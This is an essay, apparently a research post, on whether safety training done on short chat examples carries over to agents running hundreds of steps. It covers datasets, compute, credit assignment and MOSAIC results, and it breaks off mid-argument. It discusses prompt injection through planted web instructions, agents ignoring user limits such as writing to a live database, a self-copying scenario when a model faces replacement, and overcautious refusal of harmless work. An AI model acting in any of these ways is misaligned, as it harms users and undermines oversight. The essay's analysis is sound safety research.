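# Short Safety Training and Long Agent Runs: Whether Safe Behaviour Carries Over

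## Training episodes, context length and agent runs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use these models to build assistants, which answer a question and wait for the next one, and agents, which work on a task by themselves. An agent reads files, runs commands, checks the results and decides what to do next. The companies also train their models to behave safely. This includes refusing to explain how to make nerve gas, keeping to limits that a user has set, and leaving alone machines unrelated to the task.

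Most of this safety training uses short texts, typically one request and one reply, while agents work through far longer ones. Whether the safe behaviour carries over to longer texts is an open question, and it has mattered in practice since companies began leaving agents to work for hours or days at a time.

### Where in training a model learns to behave safely

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, cut into tokens. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one, and 500 tokens of English are roughly 375 words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The model learns grammar, facts, programming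 and a fair sense of how both careful and malicious people write. Developers may filter out the worst text, but they have mostly not yet shown the model which of these people to resemble.

Supervised fine-tuning begins to do that, using the same formula on different text. Human writers or other models produce example outputs, and the model learns to reproduce them. A safety example might pair a request for malware with a polite refusal. Refusal-pattern training uses such pairs without teaching the reasons for refusing. Character-based training uses texts meant to instil values, reasons and a stable self-description, in the hope that safe behaviour will follow from them.

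The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score r. The scores are fitted so that the probability of people preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. If people prefer a refusal to a recipe for poison, the refusal should score higher, and training then makes the language model more likely to refuse. In the standard form, each training episode ends after the model writes one reply and gets one score.

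In reinforcement learning on tasks, by contrast, the model tries to solve a problem, often with real tools and over many steps, and a program checks the result, such as whether code passes its tests or a number is right. Training makes whatever the model did in successful attempts more likely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that programming and mathematics suit this method because software can easily verify a correct answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Good conduct during a task often has the same problem. A test suite checks whether the code works, but not whether the agent opened a file that the user had asked it to leave alone, unless the developer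 writes a check for that too.

Models learn safe behaviour mainly from supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, where the examples are short. They practise long runs mainly in reinforcement learning on tasks, where the reward is mostly for completing the task. This division is clear enough to raise doubt about whether safe behaviour carries over to long runs, but it is not strict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes training one long-running model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and reports safer behaviour as a result.

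### A coding agent beside a refusal

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to move a payment service from one database library to another, and tells it not to touch the live customer database. The agent opens a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads the error message, then tries again. Each action and its result make up one step. A step takes about 500 tokens, of which the model writes 200 (a short note on what it is trying, then a command) and the tool returns 300. If the agent finishes after 400 steps, the run comes to about 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 words, the length of a long novel.

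The full sequence of inputs, actions and results in this run is its trajectory, and the number of steps, here 400, is its horizon. The model only produces text, so it cannot run a command itself. The software around it, called the scaffold, takes the command out of that text, runs it, adds the output to the model's input and calls the model again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists several scaffolds it chooses between when testing a model, including two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

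The context is all the text the model can see when it produces its next output. At step 1 it holds little more than the programmer's request. By step 300 it has grown to about 150,000 tokens, and the programmer's warning about the customer database is near the beginning. The context may also leave out parts of the trajectory. Every model has a maximum context length, and when a run approaches it, the scaffold may cut old material or replace it with a summary. The model at step 300 may then have only a paraphrase of the warning, or no mention of it at all.

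Token counts for agent runs need care for a related reason. The scaffold calls the model once per step and passes in everything so far each time. A run of 400 steps, at about 500 tokens each, produces a text 200,000 tokens long, but a meter that counts input tokens at every call would show about 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 399), or 40 million. Both counts are correct, but only the 200,000 figure measures how long the context became.

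In the safety example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wireless network, and the model declines and explains why. The exchange takes perhaps 500 tokens. In training, it is one complete episode, meaning one training example or practice run from its first input to its last scored output. Its horizon is 1, and the whole episode is as long as a single step of the coding agent.

### How long agents run now

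The best-known figures on long tasks come from METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon therefore measures task difficulty and is unrelated to the step count defined above. People often misread these figures, and METR states that a time horizon is not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They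 write in one go what a person would write in stages, and they look fewer things up.

With that caveat, measured time horizons have climbed steeply. In January METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the second number literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for some of those are guesses. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,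 2026), focuses on evidence about AI research. According to Newsroom America, it adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones.

Two critiques make time horizons harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for the models, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark with the companies' own data about real work. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of about 4 hours at 80% success. Naam puts the corresponding figure for real tasks at about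 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, the latter after he adjusted for unclear requests and broken tools.

That is a serious objection to treating METR's horizons as forecasts of useful work. It matters less for safety, because an agent that eventually fails at its task can still take several hundred steps first, and any of them can go wrong.

The figures for the length of actual runs come from developers, who give them in hours and days. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's claim of late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours, during which it built a workplace chat application. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the actions of its long-running models may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". Both companies sell these systems and are describing the upper end of what they can do, so their statements are little guide to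 the typical session. If a step takes thirty seconds, the 400-step coding agent finishes in three hours and twenty minutes, which is short compared with a 30-hour run of 3,600 steps.

Some other published figures can be mistaken for run lengths. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, announced a system that can do research tasks "that would take a skilled researcher a few days", which describes the researcher's time rather than the system's. A second post of the same name, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, reported on how much the company's own researchers use agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026), each researcher now runs 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times the level in May. A Russian news item, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46%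 коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work as one workday. That comes to nearly 46 hours of agent work per calendar day, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once; two thirds of them ran four or more at peak times. The total could consist of a few very long trajectories or hundreds of ten-minute ones. The median researcher's spending, about $2,400 a day at list prices in October, does not show run length either. Converting hours or dollars into steps or context length would require further data on each session.

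### Four things "longer" can mean

The coding agent's run is longer than the refusal example in at least four ways, and they need not go together.

A long agent run has more tokens than a short training episode, and the model also makes more decisions during it. When a user pastes a 150,000-token code base into a conversation and asks a single question about it, the context is also long, but the model decides only once.

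A long agent run involves more decisions. A coding agent that chooses an action 400 times could break a rule with any of those choices. An agent can also make many decisions with a short context if its scaffold clears the history every few steps. A company can also increase the number of decisions without lengthening any run by running a hundred agents in parallel. METR makes a similar distinction about task difficulty, noting that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

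In a long agent run, the model wrote more of the context itself. At 200 tokens a step, the coding agent has written 80,000 tokens by the end, and it bases each new action on what it has written so far. If it wrote at step 40 that the live database "is probably a test copy", that guess is part of the context at step 41 and, unless the scaffold cuts it, at step 400. In the refusal example, a person wrote the request, and the model's only text is the reply in progress. A model that reasons privately for 50,000 tokens before giving one answer is an intermediate case, because it builds on a lot of its own text but makes only one decision that anyone else sees.

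A long agent run also makes more changes in the world. The refusal changes nothing outside the conversation, but the coding agent edits files, installs packages and may restart a service, so its situation at step 300 is partly the result of its own actions. This kind of length is the least closely related to the other three, because an agent can read files for 200 steps without altering anything, while a single command can delete a database.

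An experiment that lengthens one of these and holds the others fixed tests only the effect of that one. For example, padding a harmful request with 100,000 tokens of irrelevant text gives some evidence about long contexts but very little about what an agent does after 300 decisions.

### The question

A model assigns a probability p(a | c) to each possible next output a, given a context c. Training on the refusal example adjusts these probabilities for a context of a few hundred tokens in which a person has just asked for something harmful. At step 300, the coding agent applies the same model to 150,000 tokens of commands, error messages and its own notes, in which nobody has asked for anything harmful. That context is out of distribution for the safety training: it is unlike the training data, and the training did not directly test behaviour there. The horizon mismatch is the gap between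 the horizons a system trained on and those it meets in use, here between 1 and 400.

For safe behaviour to carry over from short training episodes to long agent runs, the model must keep a safe disposition, meaning a tendency to act within its safety rules across situations. This is separate from its ability to follow those rules. If the agent writes to the customer database because the warning has dropped out of its context, it was unable to comply. If it restates the warning but writes to the database anyway because that is the quickest way to make the tests pass, its disposition failed. These failures need different remedies, but they can look identical in a log of the agent's actions.

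A safe disposition learned in short episodes may also hold in long trajectories. Much of what models learn from short exchanges carries over without special effort. For example, a model that learned to be polite in 500 tokens is usually still polite at token 150,000. Safety rules may carry over less reliably, because they sometimes prevent an agent from finishing a task, which politeness rarely does.

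## Why safety training examples are short

### How long the examples are

The best-known public dataset for safety training is HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic's researchers made it. Hired workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn. In ordinary conversations, they chose the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply, so that training could steer the model away from such replies.

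*Llama 2* (2023) reports Meta's measurements of the dataset. The harmless part has 43,966 comparisons, in which a conversation up to and including one reply averages 3 turns and 152.5 tokens, compared with 251.5 tokens in the helpful part. With one reply counted per comparison, the entire harmless part is about 6.7 million tokens, as much text as 34 runs of the coding agent described above.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), from Peking University, has more comparisons but equally short requests. It contains 166,800 comparisons between answers to 44,600 prompts, covering 19 kinds of harm from cybercrime to animal abuse. The average prompt is 28.1 tokens long, or about 21 words. Prompts in BeaverTails, a sister dataset, averaged 18.5 tokens. The increase came from asking a model to add background to each request, such as why the user wants to poison his boss.

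Researchers still train on both datasets. *Suan* (2026), a safety-training method from September, uses 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and about 27,000 samples from PKU-SafeRLHF. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses only HH-RLHF examples of up to 512 tokens, roughly the length of one step of the coding agent, which still leaves 35,908 harmless examples. Other public safety data look similar. Of the 144 open datasets that *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviews, 88 consist of chat-style prompts and 24 of multiple-choice questions. The open safety datasets used to fine-tune the model in *LLM360 K2* (2025) are also all chats, some with a single turn.

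Public datasets are an imperfect guide to what companies use, partly because researchers built most of them (112 of 144, according to *SafetyPrompts*) for testing. The private data that Meta collected for Llama 2 averaged 3.9 turns and 798.5 tokens per example, counting helpfulness and safety data together. These examples were longer than those in HH-RLHF but still shorter than two steps of an agent's work.

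Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reports that nearly all the harmlessness training environments for the Claude 4 models were chats with a user, without any tool calls. The broader mix of data meant to make those models helpful, honest and harmless was mostly standard chat-based RLHF data, with no agents using tools. Claude 4's safety episodes therefore mostly lacked the repeated cycle of action and result that fills an agent's context. Chats can be long, though, so this does not tell us how many tokens the episodes had.

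### Reading and labelling

A person who reads 250 words a minute needs a minute and a half to read a 500-token example and ten hours to read the coding agent's 400-step trajectory, which is about 150,000 words long. RLHF requires a person to compare two trajectories and choose the safer one, so each comparison takes 20 hours of reading. Ji and colleagues had a team of just over 28 annotators. To compare 1,000 pairs, 28 people would each spend about 18 working weeks reading.

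In practice, reviewers would not read every word of a trajectory. Much of it is test output, and a search for commands that touch the live customer database would find the worst violation in seconds. But a search finds only the violations someone thought to look for, and human judges are most useful for the unexpected ones.

Developers ran into the same problem when they taught models to use long documents. In *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, on Alibaba's models with contexts of up to a million tokens, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call human annotation for long-context tasks expensive and unreliable. They had a model write questions about a passage from a long document, then had a model-based agent answer them by working through the whole document, partly in chunks. The survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) describes synthetic data as a common solution for the same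 reason. Synthetic data works well for questions about documents because the document contains the answer, but it is harder to check whether an agent acted properly.

Labels can mislead even when the text is short. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) combines 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, checks them with a model, and keeps only the 11.8% in which the preferred reply is safe and the other is not. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the check found 82.2% of the preferred replies unsafe, mostly because the label in that dataset means "the safer of the two", and both replies may be bad. The problem would probably be worse with long trajectories. If two 400-step runs each break a rule, training on the "safer" label would still reward one of them.

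### Compute

Trajectories also take more compute than short examples, because 1,000 short examples contain 0.5 million tokens and 1,000 trajectories contain 200 million.

| | 1,000 short examples (500 tokens each) | 1,000 trajectories (200,000 tokens each) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.5 million | 200 million | 400 |
| Reading time at 250 words a minute | 25 hours | 10,000 hours | 400 |
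| Pairs of tokens to compare in attention | 125 million | 20 trillion | 160,000 |

The last row is explained by attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention is how the agent at step 300 can use a warning from step 1. In its standard form, it compares every token with every token before it. The 10th token requires 9 comparisons and the 100,000th requires 99,999, so a text of n tokens requires about n²/2 in total. A text 400 times longer therefore requires about 400², or 160,000, times as many comparisons.

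Total processing time grows less steeply with length than attention time does, because the model also does a lot of work on each token separately, and that work grows only in proportion to length. Yang and colleagues put attention's share at over 90% of the processing time for a text of a million tokens. If the share is exactly 90% and the other work takes 1 unit of time per token, attention takes 9 units per token at a million tokens, 1.8 at 200,000 and almost none at 500. A 200,000-token trajectory then takes 200,000 × 2.8 = 560,000 units, roughly 1,100 times as long as a 500-token example, which takes about 500. This is a rough estimate for one family of models, and the true ratio may be lower, since developers can skip most of the comparisons in attention. Long texts also take up a lot of memory on the training hardware.

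Reinforcement learning takes more compute still, because the model has to generate each trajectory itself, usually several per task. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes sampling 8 replies to each query. Eight attempts at the coding task would total 1.6 million tokens. The developer can run them in parallel, but at the pace assumed earlier each one still takes more than three hours.

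A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between length and variety. One trajectory uses as many tokens as 400 short examples, which could cover 400 different harmful requests. If the developer expects the model to behave much the same way in long texts as in short ones, variety is the better choice.

### One score for hundreds of actions

Suppose that the developer pays for the trajectories anyway and someone gives each a score. The coding agent works well for 299 steps, writes to the live customer database at step 300, and works well again until the end. The run gets a low score. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model's internal numbers then change in proportion to

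(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log p(aₜ | cₜ)

where R is the score, b is the average score for attempts at the same task, aₜ is the action at step t and cₜ is the context at that step. The term ∇ log p(aₜ | cₜ) is the adjustment that would make the action at step t more probable. When R is below b, training makes all 400 actions less probable, including the 399 that were fine. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

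The model can still learn from long runs. The harmless actions also appear in runs that score well, so over enough runs the increases and decreases in their probability roughly cancel, while the write to the database keeps getting less likely. But generating enough long runs is expensive. In a short example, the model acts once, and the score applies to that action.

Scoring each step separately would help, but it would require 400 judgements per run and still miss some harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that an agent's complex actions often consist of basic ones that look benign individually. For example, copying a table of customers and opening a connection to an outside server are both normal steps, but together they could leak customer data.

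### Reward models for long texts

People need to label only enough comparisons to train the reward model, which then does most of the scoring. But if all of those comparisons are short, the model's scores for long texts are untested. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives two reasons for keeping reinforcement learning to short instructions: too few reward models provide suitable signals for long-context tasks, and the training takes a lot of computing.

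Reward models already struggle with fine distinctions in short texts. Meta tested Llama 2's safety reward model on pairs of replies that people had compared. The model scored the same reply higher 94.3% of the time when people thought one was significantly better, but 55.3% of the time when they saw hardly any difference. Guessing would give 50%. An agent's misstep may matter a great deal and still be hard to spot if it is one command among 200,000 tokens.

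Anthropic had trouble judging texts that were unfamiliar but not especially long. Kutasov and colleagues tried to select good training examples from transcripts in which an AI system has an opportunity to do something unethical, using scores from the reward model they used for RLHF. This worked even worse than a simple filter in which a language model checked that the assistant had not taken the opportunity. They think the reward model was poor at recognising proper behaviour in such situations. The transcripts in their filtered set averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the difficulty appeared in texts much shorter than a 400-step run.

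Language models with long contexts can now act as judges, which weakens this cause more than the others. The cause remains, though, because people still have to read long runs to check that the judge is right about them, and that takes time.

### Environments, and harm that comes late

Harmful requests are easy to write. Ji and colleagues picked 30 examples for each kind of harm, drafted safety guidelines for models to violate, and had language models write similar requests. Models wrote 77.6% of the prompts in the dataset.

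A training task for the coding agent needs a working payment service, a database of invented but believable customers, a test suite, and software that resets everything after each attempt. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the difference between a question and an agent task with an invented case in which an AI system learns that its developer is about to replace it. The question version takes a few short paragraphs to state the relevant facts and ask the model whether it would copy itself. In the agent version, the same news appears in a colleague's cheerful email, between a fire safety policy and a chat about lunch. They argue that training on agent tasks requires much more labour to set up and more compute than training on questions, and that the behaviour is harder to evaluate accurately. They also doubt that one good environment would be enough, because customers can put the model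 into many scaffolds the developer has never seen.

That is a judgement with no cost figure behind it, but the sizes of the available datasets are consistent with it. Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of safety tasks for agents, has about 2,000 tasks in 349 environments, compared with 44,600 prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF.

A run that turns harmful late is even harder to produce. The danger in a harmful request is in the first sentence, but to train the coding agent on the decision at step 300, the developer has to build a task in which touching the live database becomes tempting only after hours of legitimate work. The agent also has to reach that point through its own actions, and it may instead solve the problem another way or give up at step 90. If one run in 20 reached the temptation, each useful example would take 20 runs, or up to 4 million tokens. The developer could use less compute by giving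 the model a ready-made history of 299 steps and training only on what it does next. But another system, or an earlier version of the model, wrote that history, so the agent does not face the results of its own decisions.

### Why short data seemed to be enough

These costs would be a strong reason to use short examples even if developers had expected worse results from them. Until recently, developers had some evidence that short examples worked almost as well as long ones.

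The clearest finding comes from the Qwen team, who used only short instructions in reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Turbo, a model built for long contexts. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* says this still significantly improved how well the model met human preferences in long-context tasks. A month later, Yang and colleagues published figures for three models trained on pairs of answers in samples of up to 8,192 tokens. After the training, the models' scores on LongBench-Chat, a set of questions about long texts, rose from 7.32 to 8.08, from 8.56 to 8.76 and from 7.60 to 8.34.

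These results are encouraging, but they are little evidence about safety. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, training on such pairs was for mathematics, coding, instruction following and logical reasoning, and the Qwen team dealt with harmlessness at another stage. The test measures the quality of single answers about long texts, not an agent's repeated decisions. Short training helped, but the team did not compare it with reinforcement learning on long texts, which might have helped more. "Short" is also relative, since in the preceding stage, supervised fine-tuning, the team counted anything up to 32,768 tokens as short, a limit more than 200 times the length of the average harmless example in HH-RLHF.

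Meta's results were more mixed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that supervised fine-tuning on short data alone caused significant losses in the long-context abilities the model had gained in pretraining. Making 0.1% of the data long and synthetic gave the best balance between short and long tasks. Meta then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Using only short data for DPO did not harm long-context performance, provided the model was already good at long tasks. Meta suspected this was because DPO involved fewer training steps. It therefore kept the preference data short, although it added some long safety examples to protect against one kind of attack.

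Later papers disagree about whether long data helps in supervised fine-tuning. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) found that short instruction data gave strong results on long tasks, and that adding even 1% synthetic long data made them worse. The researchers suggest that synthetic long data may have helped earlier models by making up for too little long text in pretraining, or by offsetting Meta's far larger set of short instructions. *Instella* (2025), however, reports a notable benefit from synthetic long instructions for its own model. It also found that DPO on texts of at most 2,000 tokens still improved results on long tasks, which agrees with the Qwen team's finding on preference training.

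The case for short preference data is fairly good for general ability, where three separate teams found either a benefit or no harm. They measured whether a model can do what a long text requires, so their results don't show whether it will keep to a rule when breaking it would help finish the task.

### How far safety training has followed

Companies have had good reasons to pay for long episodes in capability training. A test suite scores a 400-step coding run in seconds, without anyone reading it. Public code projects provide ready-made environments, many with tests. Credit assignment and compute are still obstacles, but an agent that can finish a day's work is worth a lot of money. Safety training can rarely rely on such tests, because they usually don't measure how the agent behaved during the run.

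Training texts differ in length even within a single model. Yang and colleagues used texts of up to 262,144 tokens in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but at most 8,192 in preference training, a 32-fold difference. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young wrote in March 2026 that the leading alignment methods, in their standard form, still mostly compare two text outputs for one short input, and that when developers train models on multi-step work and tool use, they typically do so to make them more capable.

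Kutasov and colleagues say that chat-based data was sufficient when people mainly used the models for chat, but not when the models used tools as agents. They write that, as companies scale up reinforcement learning on tasks, it is no longer safe to assume that the standard data for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour will generalise as well as before. This is a significant change from the view in the Qwen and Llama reports, although it concerns a different property of the models.

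Anthropic's remedies have so far changed the kind of data more than its length. It added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing chat environments, which improved behaviour in tests of agents. But the model never needed the tools and a human user was always present, so these episodes were still chats. Anthropic also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on synthetic scenarios that tempt an AI system to act unethically. In its experiments with such scenarios, about 10,000 transcripts totalled 30 million tokens, or about 3,000 each, which is the length of six steps of the coding agent. OpenAI has gone further by training the long-running model mentioned above to retain its instructions better over long runs.

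*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, gives the most detailed public account of safety training on whole trajectories. In its method, MOSAIC, the agent writes a plan at each step, decides whether to write out a safety check, and then acts, answers or refuses. Refusing is an action like any other, and it ends the run. The researchers used MOSAIC to train three small models on Agent-SafetyBench.

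MOSAIC deals with the labelling problem by having a language model judge compare runs of the same task. Suppose a web page contains planted instructions to enter the user's password. One run refuses at once, and another follows the instructions as far as the login form and then stops. Neither gives the password away, so a judge scoring each run separately may rate them about the same. A judge that sees both together can prefer the one that refused early. The model makes four attempts at each task, and the judge compares every pair, which takes six comparisons. An attempt earns 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie, so it can earn up to 3. The total reward also includes up to 2 points for correct formatting, minus a penalty for steps longer than 400 tokens.

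Agarwal and colleagues tested whether comparing runs helps by training one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, a second time with a separate score for each run. On AgentHarm, a test in which users ask agents to do malicious things, the model refused 87% of harmful tasks when trained with comparisons and 79% when trained with separate scores. Instructions planted in tool results or the environment succeeded in 33% of cases with comparisons and 44% with separate scores.

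The results of the whole method varied a lot between models:

| Before → after MOSAIC | Harm score on AgentHarm | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Success of malicious instructions planted in the user's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% |

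Qwen2.5-7B became clearly safer. Phi-4 became somewhat less safe, but much more willing to do harmless work it had been refusing. Agarwal and colleagues present this as the method correcting each model's main weakness. That is a fair reading of Phi-4's excessive caution, but the method would not have suited a developer who only wanted to make Phi-4 safer.

Comparing whole runs also leaves some of the earlier problems unsolved. The judge detects when a violation happened, but the model still receives one reward for the entire run, so the credit assignment problem remains. The reward is relative, so if all four attempts break a rule, the least bad one still gets the highest reward. Longer runs give the judge more to read. For the 400-step coding agent, the judge would read 2.4 million tokens per task across six pairwise comparisons, with 400,000 tokens in its context at a time. Agent-SafetyBench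 includes both single-step and multi-step tasks, so success there is only weak evidence that the method would work on runs of several hundred steps.

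## The argument that short training may not cover long runs

The argument for doubting that short safety training covers long runs has three premises. A "history" here means everything in the model's context when it produces an output.

1. Safety training constrains a model's behaviour only on the histories it samples.
2. Agents in use reach histories that safety training almost never samples.
3. Several different rules fit the short training data equally well.
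4. The training data therefore do not settle which rule an agent follows late in a long run.

If the argument is right, an agent's safety data give no assurance that it will behave well at step 300, although it may.

### What a low training loss guarantees

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a model's output probabilities its policy, and write π(a | h) for the probability of output a after history h. Let ℓ(h) be the probability that the model breaks a safety rule after h. Safety training draws histories from a distribution D and tries to make the average failure rate small:

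Σ D(h) ℓ(h)

In practice the developer minimises something easier to compute, such as the average of −log π(refusal | h), but the reasoning is the same.

At step t of a real run, the histories come from another distribution, dₜ, and the failure rate is Σ dₜ(h) ℓ(h). This distribution depends on the policy itself. When the agent takes action a after history h and the tools return o, the three together make up the next history, which has probability

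dₜ₊₁(h, a, o) = dₜ(h) × π(a | h) × P(o | h, a)

where P(o | h, a) is the probability of getting that result. If training makes the coding agent more likely to guess at step 40 that the live database is a test copy, more of its histories at step 300 will contain that guess. A developer therefore can't collect the right histories once and for all before training, because training changes which histories the agent meets.

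A low average failure rate in training limits failures in use only where the distributions of histories in training and in use overlap. If no history is more than C times as likely at step t as in training, the failure rate at step t is at most C times the training average. Suppose one training history in 10,000 is long, and the model breaks a rule after every long history but never after a short one. Its failure rate averages 0.01% in training but is 100% at step 300 if all histories there are long. The bound allows this because C is at least 10,000. If training contains no long histories, no finite C exists, and the training average does not limit failures at step 300.

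*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for conversations. An attacker opens with a message longer than any prompt in the training data. Every later history contains that message, so none is a training prompt. Suppose two policies behave identically on the training prompts, but on all other prompts the first always replies safely and the second never does. They have the same training loss, but over T turns the first gives no unsafe replies and the second gives T.

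The proof is sound, but it applies to far more than long runs. A 20-word request that is missing from the training data also has probability zero there, so the same construction yields two policies that agree in training and differ on every new short request. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies to any training on finitely many examples, including their own method. Yet models refuse many harmful requests they have never seen, so probability zero in training can't be the whole reason to worry. Long runs are a special concern only if 150,000 tokens of tool output differ from the training examples in ways that change what the model does, and a new 20-word request usually does not.

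### How an agent's histories differ

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly criticise the use of questionnaires to test a model's safety, but they argue that alignment training has the same weakness because it also mostly scores short texts. In their view, developers who rely on such training make two assumptions. The first, "Training-Scaffold-generalization", is that a model trained on plain text will also behave well once a scaffold turns it into an agent. The second, "Training-Situation-generalization", is that good behaviour will extend from the training examples to the real situations the model meets. They concentrate on scaffolds, which they think researchers have neglected, and name four differences between an agent and a model that answers a question.

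| | Model answering a question | Coding agent at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A short description that states the relevant facts | 150,000 tokens of files, error messages and notes, from which the model has to work out what matters |
| Outputs | Text, often a choice between given options | Commands that change files and services, in combinations nobody listed beforehand |
| Interaction | Usually a single reply | Each result affects the next action, and earlier actions have already changed the project |
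| Internal processing | Often no reasoning before the answer, and no memory | Reasoning, stored notes and plans that the agent keeps revising |

They offer some evidence that such differences matter. Models often change their answers after trivial changes in wording, so it would be surprising if a completely different kind of input had no effect. In one experiment they cite, a simple scaffold raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%. This is a change in ability rather than conduct, but it shows that a scaffold can make the same model act very differently. They also cite tests in which agents carried out harmful requests that the same models refused in chat.

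Only some of these differences grow with the length of a run. At step 1 the coding agent already writes commands instead of prose and works inside a scaffold. Its inputs and its interaction with the project keep changing after that, but much of the gap that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe is there from the start. If they are right, many failures should show up early, and short agent episodes could fix them. They do write in a footnote that short-term safety training "provides little pressure against undesirable behaviors over long contexts". They call their evidence preliminary and say it is unclear how much models and agents generally differ.

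### Two rules that agree on every training example

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 harmful requests, each in a context of at most 4,000 tokens. Here are two rules the model might learn:

- **Rule A:** refuse harmful requests.
- **Rule B:** refuse harmful requests that come early in a short context.

Suppose a model following either rule refuses with 99% probability on every training example. The loss per example is then −log 0.99, or about 0.010, in both cases. Past 4,000 tokens, the model with rule A still refuses 99% of the time, while the model with rule B refuses 5% of the time. The developer can't tell the two models apart from the training loss or from any test that stays under 4,000 tokens.

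One long example would change this. If the developer replaces one of the 1,000 requests with a request at token 150,000, the average loss under rule A stays at 0.010. Under rule B, that example has a loss of −log 0.05, about 3.0, which raises the average by 30%, to 0.013. Training could then reduce the loss by moving the model away from rule B. On this view, Meta's decision to add some long safety examples to Llama 3's supervised fine-tuning data was a precaution that took little effort.

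Even rule A would not protect the customer database, because nobody asks the coding agent for anything harmful. Protecting it would take a broader rule, such as "avoid harmful actions, whether or not someone asks for them", which fits the 1,000 examples just as well. An agent that learned only rule A could therefore refuse every harmful request at token 150,000 and still write to the live database.

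A model could behave as rule B describes without storing the rule as a sentence or counting tokens. In every training example, the harmful request is the last thing a person wrote and fills most of the context. If the model's tendency to refuse depends partly on those cues, it could weaken as they disappear. Rule A is shorter to state, which might suggest that it is easier to learn.

Experiments on arithmetic give some reason to doubt that safe behaviour learned in short training will carry over to long runs. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to add numbers of up to 16 digits. Networks trained only on addition struggled with longer numbers. Their training data fit a rule for adding numbers of any length and a rule limited to 16 digits equally well, and they learned something closer to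 the limited rule.

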